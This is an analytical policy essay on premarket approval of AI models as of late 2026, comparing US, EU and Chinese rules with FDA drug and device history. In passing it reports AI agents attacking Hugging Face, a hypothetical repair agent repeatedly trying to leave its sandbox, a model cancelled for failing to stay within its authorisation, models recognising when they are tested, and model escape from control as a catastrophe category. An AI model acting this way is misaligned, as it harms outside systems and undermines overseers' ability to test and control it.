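| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer test? | Must it state the use in advance? | Does an outsider check the tests? | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
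| US executive order of 2 June | In force | No | No | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Not formally | No | Officials analysed Fable 5 | Yes, in effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes, but nobody approves the use | Yes, for the largest developers | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
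| Senate draft | No published text | Undecided | Unknown | Undecided | Yes, but the extent is undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Only through a judge |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | Yes, by promise | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Yes | Only for a few systems | A notified body can withhold a certificate from those few |
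| EU AI Act, most capable general models | In force | Yes | Only in general terms | Not necessarily | Only after release |
| China's registration of generative AI | In force | Yes | Partly | Yes, officials do | Yes |

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the American bills let a model go on sale unless an official finds a sufficient reason to stop it. The last column does not show this difference. If the evidence were as weak as the repair agent's 3,000 clean tests, an official with only an emergency power would have no grounds to act. Among American rules for AI products, the FDA's device rules come closest to a yes in every column, but they cover only medical uses.

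### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose them.

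The order does not authorise officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. An earlier version had a 90-day review period, but the White House withdrew it when technology executives had already assembled for the signing. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, an analysis from the law firm Jenner & Block, take the final order's shorter period as a sign that the White House and the industry were worried about making regulation more likely. They also point out that a company that declines a review could face criticism if its model later harms national security, so even a voluntary scheme puts some pressure on developers.

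The benchmark has two weaknesses as a safety test. It measures only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but gives useful help with biological weapons. Its threshold is also secret, so developers can't tell in advance whether their models are covered, though keeping the test tasks secret is sensible. The order also sets no pass mark for release, since the benchmark determines only which models the government may ask to see.

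The ban on licensing also applies only to how officials may interpret one section of the order. It does not change their powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that cited national security authorities. It ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown.

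Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but that the company understood officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

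In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he objected to the government "picking the customers", not to extensive safety testing.

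MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic also added classifiers to block harmful cybersecurity requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, would handle some routine coding and debugging tasks until the company had refined the classifiers. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses. An agency with a formal veto might have attached similar conditions to an approval.

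The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes an FDA for AI, which it expects to punish companies out of political favour, but it argues that the improvised version is in some ways worse. A regulator created by statute has to publish its reasons, decide on technical grounds, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged bypass from the press. According to Cato, the government based its case on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation, although Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe.

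Most of this criticism is convincing. Nobody outside the talks can tell what Fable 5 failed, what it later passed, or whether the new classifiers fixed the problem. If the bypass was real and serious, officials may have been right to act within hours, but they could have published a redacted explanation in the following weeks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The ban makes published reasons more important, though it doesn't prove a political motive.

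Cato is less convincing when it blames the executive order's evaluation process. Agencies had until 1 August to design that process, and officials suspended Fable 5 under export-control powers instead. Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic says it had cooperated, so the episode suggests instead that passing an informal review does not protect a developer if officials change their minds. A formal approval would at least oblige the government to explain what new evidence justified reversing it.

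### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives richer developers more duties (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

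| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" for continuing assessment |

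The report on a new model must include the model's intended use, any restrictions, and the results of risk assessments. The report resembles part of a dossier, but the developer may publish it when it releases the model, and no official has to read it first. A developer could describe the intended use as "general assistance" without breaking the law, unless it knowingly made a false or misleading statement.

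Registration under the bill is also weaker than a licence, because a developer does not have to meet any safety standard to register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement covering matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the penalty for doing so is $10,000 a day.

The licensed verifier comes closest to judging whether a model should be on sale. It assesses whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to Hinton's "more good than harm", except that the verifier weighs benefits only against catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm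 must come from a weapon, an attack or crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

An unfavourable assessment does not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. The verifier only has to report every six months, although it has seven days to file an extra report if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship after 75 days, so a developer could release and replace a model between two regular reports.

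The developer chooses a licensed verifier but cannot hide an unfavourable report, because the verifier sends it to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The department can also demand an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be thorough, but the bill weakens that incentive by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

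### Emergency orders under the bill

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who may suspend or restrict the model. An order can cover development and internal use as well as release, and it can apply only to certain users or purposes, or only where safeguards are missing. It also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

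The procedure has two steps:

- A provisional order takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to show adequate evidence, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after finding that the danger still exists. A federal court in Washington can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

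The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day. The fine alone might not deter a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, which takes in about $137 million a day. However, individuals who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure would have answered some of Cato's complaints about the Fable case, because Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order, the conditions for lifting it and a hearing. But the company might not have got its models back any sooner. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, so the secretary could keep a model offline for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. That is more than twice as long as the June suspension and a long time for a business that depends on the model, though much shorter than the years the FDA needed to withdraw Makena.

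The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser security concern might still use export controls, since the bill limits only actions taken because of imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive gave so little detail that it is hard to tell whether the bill would have prevented it.

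Many serious problems would also fall below the threshold. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorisation, and a regulator with only this emergency power probably could not have ordered the cancellation. The bill would also prevent states from filling the gap. It bars them from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a model be certified or otherwise approved before release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. None of those laws requires approval before release, but the clause would stop any state from becoming the first to require it.

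### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in court. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

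The bill would require premarket approval in all but name if developers had to supply that proof, and the government had to accept it, before every release. If the secretary could ask for it only when worried, most models would be released without any review. The negotiators had not settled when developers would have to supply the proof or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

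In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately offered lawmakers its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the bill to Anthropic's June framework. That framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and submit to regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. They could pay the evaluators, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

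Anthropic's harm threshold, which is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It covers fewer causes than the Act, because the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The published summaries leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the Act includes.

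The larger difference is who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order takes effect at once and a court may review it later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one. This would protect developers well against another surprise like the one in June, but it would also put a technical and urgent decision before a judge who has probably never evaluated a model. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

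Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power to block depends on foreseeable harm and doesn't require a past disaster, but the government would have to argue from smaller incidents that a much larger one was foreseeable. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the government could have claimed that the same agents might cripple a hospital network next time, and OpenAI could have replied that they had never done anything like that. Under these bills, the government would lose that argument if the evidence was unclear, whereas the developer would lose it under a law that required developers to prove safety.

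### OpenAI's position and the White House accord

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, including compulsory testing. A duty to test fits almost any regime in the table. A developer that must test but may release a model despite bad results has about as much freedom as one that must publish its results. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. This is closer to approval because the evidence would come first, but it would still need an authority that can reject the demonstration.

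On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord is voluntary, focuses on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. The accord might increase demand for auditors and give them practice, but it does not legally require companies to heed an auditor's warning before releasing a model.

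### Where Congress stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's September record of the FRONTIER Act shows no step after its referral to committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

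Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so they need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Some agreement looks possible. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt risk frameworks. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk.

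The leading ideas AP lists are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" that lets companies stop their own systems. None of these necessarily requires approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. For such systems, a ban would be stricter than premarket approval, because developers could not release them whatever the test results.

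### The European Union: assessment without a regulator's approval

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring a prespecified test than any American bill does. A provider must state the system's intended purpose, define metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose, and then test the system against them before selling it. It must also keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and run a quality management system.

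For most high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who can have a loan, the provider then checks its own compliance. It signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and may start selling it. Nobody outside the company has to look at the tests beforehand. A provider can even decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it only does something like a narrow procedural task.

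Notified bodies must assess two groups of AI systems. The first is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose providers have not fully followed recognised European standards. Providers that have followed them may assess their own systems instead. The second is AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, as many lifts do. The notified body examines the documentation and can require more tests or run its own. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses a certificate, the product cannot legally go on sale.

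For that small group, the Act works much like premarket approval, except that a private organisation takes the regulator's place. For all other systems, public authorities act only after sale, when they can order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. The repair agent would probably not count as high-risk, because its use statement excludes power grids and other critical infrastructure, so its sponsor could sell it in Europe without a conformity assessment even if it repeatedly tried to leave its sandbox.

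Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand information, carry out its own evaluation and, in a serious case, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No American statute provides a power to stop a frontier model specifically for AI. The Commission would normally use its power after the model had reached the public.

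The high-risk rules are also late. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2026, Europe therefore had no practical experience of AI conformity assessment to compare with the FDA's record.

### China: registration with numerical pass marks

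China's rules come closest to requiring approval for general chatbots. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any popular chatbot. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its assessment, its test questions and accounts that officials can use to test the service. Legally, this is a filing rather than a licence, but a company that launches without it risks an order to shut the service down.

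By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Products that only connect to a registered model go through a lighter local procedure, so a small company does not have to repeat the model's tests. This is similar to letting the repair agent's sponsor rely on an approval of its base model.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 specifies the safety tests. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications. The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It must also write two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and the other of questions it should answer. The provider then tests the model on random samples of these questions.

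| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The limit on wrong refusals in the last row is a good idea that the American bills lack. The pass marks are also public and fixed in advance, unlike the threshold in the American executive order.

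The tests would reveal little about rare dangers. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, whereas the repair agent is not allowed a single failure in 30,000 tasks. A service that answers acceptably 89 percent of the time, just below the pass mark, would still have about a one in six chance of passing on a single sample of 1,000 questions. A provider that writes its own questions could privately draw new samples until it passed one. The officials' own questions are the main protection against that.

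Most of the 31 risks also concern what a chatbot says. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. Others include discrimination, unfair business practices, and violations of privacy and other rights. The final category covers accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. A political censor and a safety regulator can use the same procedure. China's experience shows that a government can make hundreds of services pass standard tests before launch, but it is much weaker evidence that such tests would catch an agent that attacks outside systems.

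The rules exempt companies that don't offer the service to the public in mainland China. A developer therefore doesn't need to register a model it uses only for its own research, and probably doesn't need to register an open-weight model it releases for users abroad.

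## The argument for premarket approval and the objections to each premise

Under the American bills, a model goes on sale unless an official finds a good enough reason to stop it. Supporters of premarket approval would reverse that default, and their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from releasing an AI model are severe and hard to reverse.
2. Developers test too little when the law leaves them alone.
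3. A duty to win approval produces evidence that would not otherwise exist.
4. A regulator can judge that evidence well enough to act on it.
5. The harm that approval prevents exceeds the cost of delay and lost competition.

The argument needs all five premises. If officials can't judge the evidence, for example, a veto only adds delay. But a premise can be true of only some kinds of AI, so the argument may justify requiring approval for only some products.

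### Severe and irreversible harm

Withdrawing a product works well when doing so stops the harm. Suppose faulty repairs by the software-repair agent cost customers $100,000 a day and the sponsor notices after ten days. The sponsor switches the agent off, which limits the damage to $1 million, and the courts decide who pays. Withdrawal achieves much less after a model has helped someone build a biological weapon, or after thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

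Opponents can reply that such disasters are still hypothetical, since no leading AI company had disclosed an incident close to that scale by late 2026. A company can also disable a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas a drug company can't remove pills from people's homes. So it might be better to start with light rules and tighten them as regulators learn.

Carpenter and Ezell favour learning of this kind but point out that if the most severe risks materialise while regulators are still learning, the resulting situation may be hard to escape. The clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because we can learn little about the damage from models that can break into a company's network by studying models that could not.

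The premise is most convincing for open weights, models that could help with weapons, and agents that can attack outside systems. It is weak for a chatbot that drafts business letters. The premise also supports controls on testing and internal use as much as on release, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the agents went on sale.

### Whether developers test too little

A developer pays for its own tests, but strangers bear part of the harm from a bad model, so the developer has a reason to stop testing too early. The market for independent tests has a further problem. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), a critique of American drug law, explains in a footnote that buyers may want independent evaluations of new drugs, but an evaluator can't easily sell them because people who don't pay will hear the results anyway. If the evaluator sells to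 drug companies instead, buyers may not trust it. AI evaluators that rely on developers for money or computing power are in much the same position.

Drug companies gave Congress some reason to worry. At the Senate hearings that led to the 1962 law, one company's former medical director complained that firms "market so many of their failures", as Peltzman reports.

The objection is that AI developers already test a great deal even though the law doesn't require it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, and Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company. But these are prominent companies under close scrutiny, and they decided for themselves what to test and when to stop.

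Prospective trials are mostly optional for the larger group of firms that make medical AI, and few choose to run them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34, or 2.5 percent, to a registered trial. Many of the other companies had tested their software in some less expensive way.

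Penalties after the fact could in principle correct this. The AI Now Institute argues that they rarely do in technology, because large companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. A company that can't sell its product without approval has a much stronger reason to comply.

### Whether approval produces new evidence

The AI Now Institute thinks one of the main lessons of drug regulation is that it produces information. It cites Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised its project, for the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies had to do research and document it before they could sell a drug. The FDA then reworked much of this material for the public, and outside experts learned from it too. The institute thinks AI today resembles the drug industry before the FDA, because the products are hard to understand and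 the leading companies have reasons to keep them that way.

This account probably gives the FDA a little too much credit. Carpenter and Ezell note that its standards depended heavily on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that work at the National Cancer Institute helped shape the phased trial. Still, the agency required every sponsor to use those methods.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, also provide some evidence by comparing medical devices in the United States with those in Europe, which required less information about them. They found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests, although those tests also delayed entry to the market and made it more expensive.

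The study of AI devices seems to contradict this. Of the 1,357 devices, 12 had results posted in the trial registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and only 3 had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally. In 28 of the 34 registered trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and 3 of the trials.

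The search may have missed some studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for published outcome studies, but they could not see companies' private data. Even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the true share would be only about 2 percent.

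### How much of the gap comes from the 510(k) route

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to clearing devices by comparison with older ones. They can't say how much, because they did not record every device's regulatory route or compare AI devices with other devices. Two other studies allow a rough estimate.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7 percent) went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo classification and 3 through premarket approval, the strictest route. If the same shares apply to the 1,357 devices, only about 6 went through premarket approval. The finding is therefore almost entirely about 510(k) and provides very little evidence about what premarket approval would achieve.

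The comparison with older devices did not necessarily cause 97 percent of the gap. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, no clinical testing was reported for 22.8 percent of the devices, which relied on their similarity to an older product. Another 68.6 percent had an analysis of existing patient data, which is weaker evidence than the formal trials reported for the remaining 8.6 percent. So in this small specialty, the comparison replaced clinical testing altogether for fewer than a quarter of the devices.

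The 510(k) rule probably contributed to that weakness as well. A company only has to match the older device, and if that device was cleared on the basis of old scans, nobody has to find out whether either one helps patients. But a stricter route would not necessarily fix this, because the FDA could approve a program for detecting fractures accurately without asking whether patients recover better.

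Three factors outside the FDA also discourage outcome trials, and would still do so under a stricter rule. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors reward start-ups for winning clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve health. Software also changes so quickly that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a long trial ends.

The histories of drugs and AI devices are therefore compatible. Companies tend to produce the evidence a regulator demands and not much more, so an approval law for AI would have to specify what evidence companies must produce.

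Even critics of the present system would clear some devices before the best evidence is available. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial with at least 2,000 people afterwards. A similar sequence for AI would combine laboratory tests before release with later studies of real use, which the regulator would need to be able to enforce.

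### Whether a regulator can judge the evidence

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help premarket approval work for medicines. The table compares their view of frontier AI in 2024 with the situation in December 2026.

| Condition | How medicine meets it | Frontier AI in 2024 | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The drug is a specific molecule | Many parties can modify a model and change its risks | Little; open weights remain the hardest case |
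| Identifiable firms | Sponsors are well known | The main developers are known, but smaller ones and deployers may not be | The EU requires developers of the largest models to notify it |
| Tests for known risks | Reviewers know many of the harms and how often they occur | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | Better tests of hacking and more incidents to study, but models can recognise tests |
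| Visible testing | Trials are registered and involve hospitals | Developers share little and may not document all their tests | Outside evaluators work inside two companies; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Visible development | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies make secret sales difficult | Large training runs are detectable, but smaller or foreign projects may not be | Little change for internal use |
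| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and a manageable number of firms | Comparable institutions are at an early stage | A few specialised auditors and the first rules for them |

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI might not yet exist. The main obstacles they saw were that a regulator might be unable to enforce demanding tests and restrictions, and that drug reviewers' methods, which depend on large samples and well-defined risks, do not suit catastrophes that nobody has observed.

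Outsiders can now see more of what the leading developers do, which weakens the first obstacle, though most of that access depends on the companies' consent. Progress on measurement is less clear. AISI can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but no one has a reliable way to convert that rate into the probability of a disaster. Some test results that show no problem are harder to trust than they were in 2024, because some models recognise when they are being tested.

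Government expertise has also grown more slowly than the task. Carpenter and Ezell mention that more than 60,000 bank examiners worked for American government agencies in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds or thousands of measurements from each bank every quarter. An AI regulator would start with a small staff and no such data series.

The best reply is that medicine didn't meet all the conditions in advance either. The FDA can see trials partly because the law makes sponsors register their experimental drugs, and the law also helps define what counts as a new drug. The US government had something like a veto over vaccines from 1902, long before modern clinical trials. Congress could similarly create some of the missing conditions by requiring AI developers to register large models and keep complete records of their tests.

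But a statute can't create a good test for an unknown danger. The premise is much stronger for the repair agent, whose failures testers can define and count, than for a frontier model that might cause an unprecedented catastrophe. For such a model, the regulator could still check the sponsor's specific claims and refuse approval when the evidence for them is poor. That is easier than estimating the probability of disaster.

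### What the 1962 drug law cost

The classic evidence against approval is Peltzman's study of the law that made drug companies prove effectiveness. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active substance new to the US market) a year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

To test whether the law caused the fall, Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

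A comparison with Britain provides a partial check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none.

Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

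The decline was real, and the British comparison suggests that a worldwide shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain it. But the model rests on only 15 annual observations and assumes that the pattern of the 1950s would have continued. The thalidomide scandal could also have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. The article leaves out the effect on drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study.

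The most important limit in applying Peltzman's study to AI is that the FDA could already block unsafe drugs before 1962. Peltzman measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and tighter control of trials to that safety veto. His result is a reason to be wary of requiring proof of benefits for every AI product, but it isn't an estimate of what a safety veto alone would cost.

### What delay and strict review cost device makers

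Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device in a new category spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in premarket approval review than later ones. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) describes the working paper's sample as 847 approvals in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007.

According to *Study*, Fierce Biotech's report on the findings, the delay added an estimated $6.7 million to an average cost of $94 million for bringing such a device to market. Small private companies made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the truly new ones. Stern cannot prove that the delay kept small companies away, but one would expect this pattern if it did.

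Technical novelty explained little of the delay, but published guidelines shortened reviews considerably. An earlier abstract of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that reviews for later entrants were about 40 percent shorter once the FDA had specified what an application should contain. An AI regulator could therefore avoid some of the delay by publishing its requirements early. This is harder for a frontier model than for a repair agent, because officials don't yet know all the tests they will want.

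*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not move. Moving from Class III to Class II usually replaced premarket approval with 510(k), and moving from Class II to Class I usually removed premarket review.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, but uncertain |
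| Companies entering for the first time | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent data |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

These effects are large, but some are based on few cases. The FDA moved only 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and the price result for Class I covers 15 types. The estimated price fall was less than half as large when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to medical procedures.

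The FDA also chose these devices because their risks seemed manageable. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Matthew Fiedler wrote that the results for Class III devices probably could not be generalised because of this selection. He also questioned the safety results, because the FDA's database added reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers at different times in the 1990s, so a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. Rogers has since added several checks, including the number of adverse events per procedure, and still finds that safety improved after devices moved to Class I.

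Rogers still calls premarket review a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products, and finds that the safety effect of moving a type of device to a lighter regulatory class depends on how long that type has existed. Rogers estimates that these moves increase serious events for newer types and reduce them for older ones, with the change coming at about 30 years for moves to Class II and 63 years for moves to Class I. Those ages don't transfer directly to AI, where a generation of models lasts months, but they do support starting with strict review for an unfamiliar kind of product and relaxing it as evidence accumulates.

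### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

None of these studies compares approval with no regulation at all. An early abstract of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* comes closer, because it uses a model of the device market to estimate what would happen under other rules. In the model, the risk would shut down the market if there were no information from required tests. American policy was close to the level that maximised the paper's measure of welfare, and Europe could have raised that measure by 20 percent by requiring more tests before sale.

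These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how buyers respond to risk. People have adopted AI very quickly despite uncertainty about its safety, so the AI market would hardly shut down without premarket approval. The greater danger is that buyers ignore a risk or that other people bear it.

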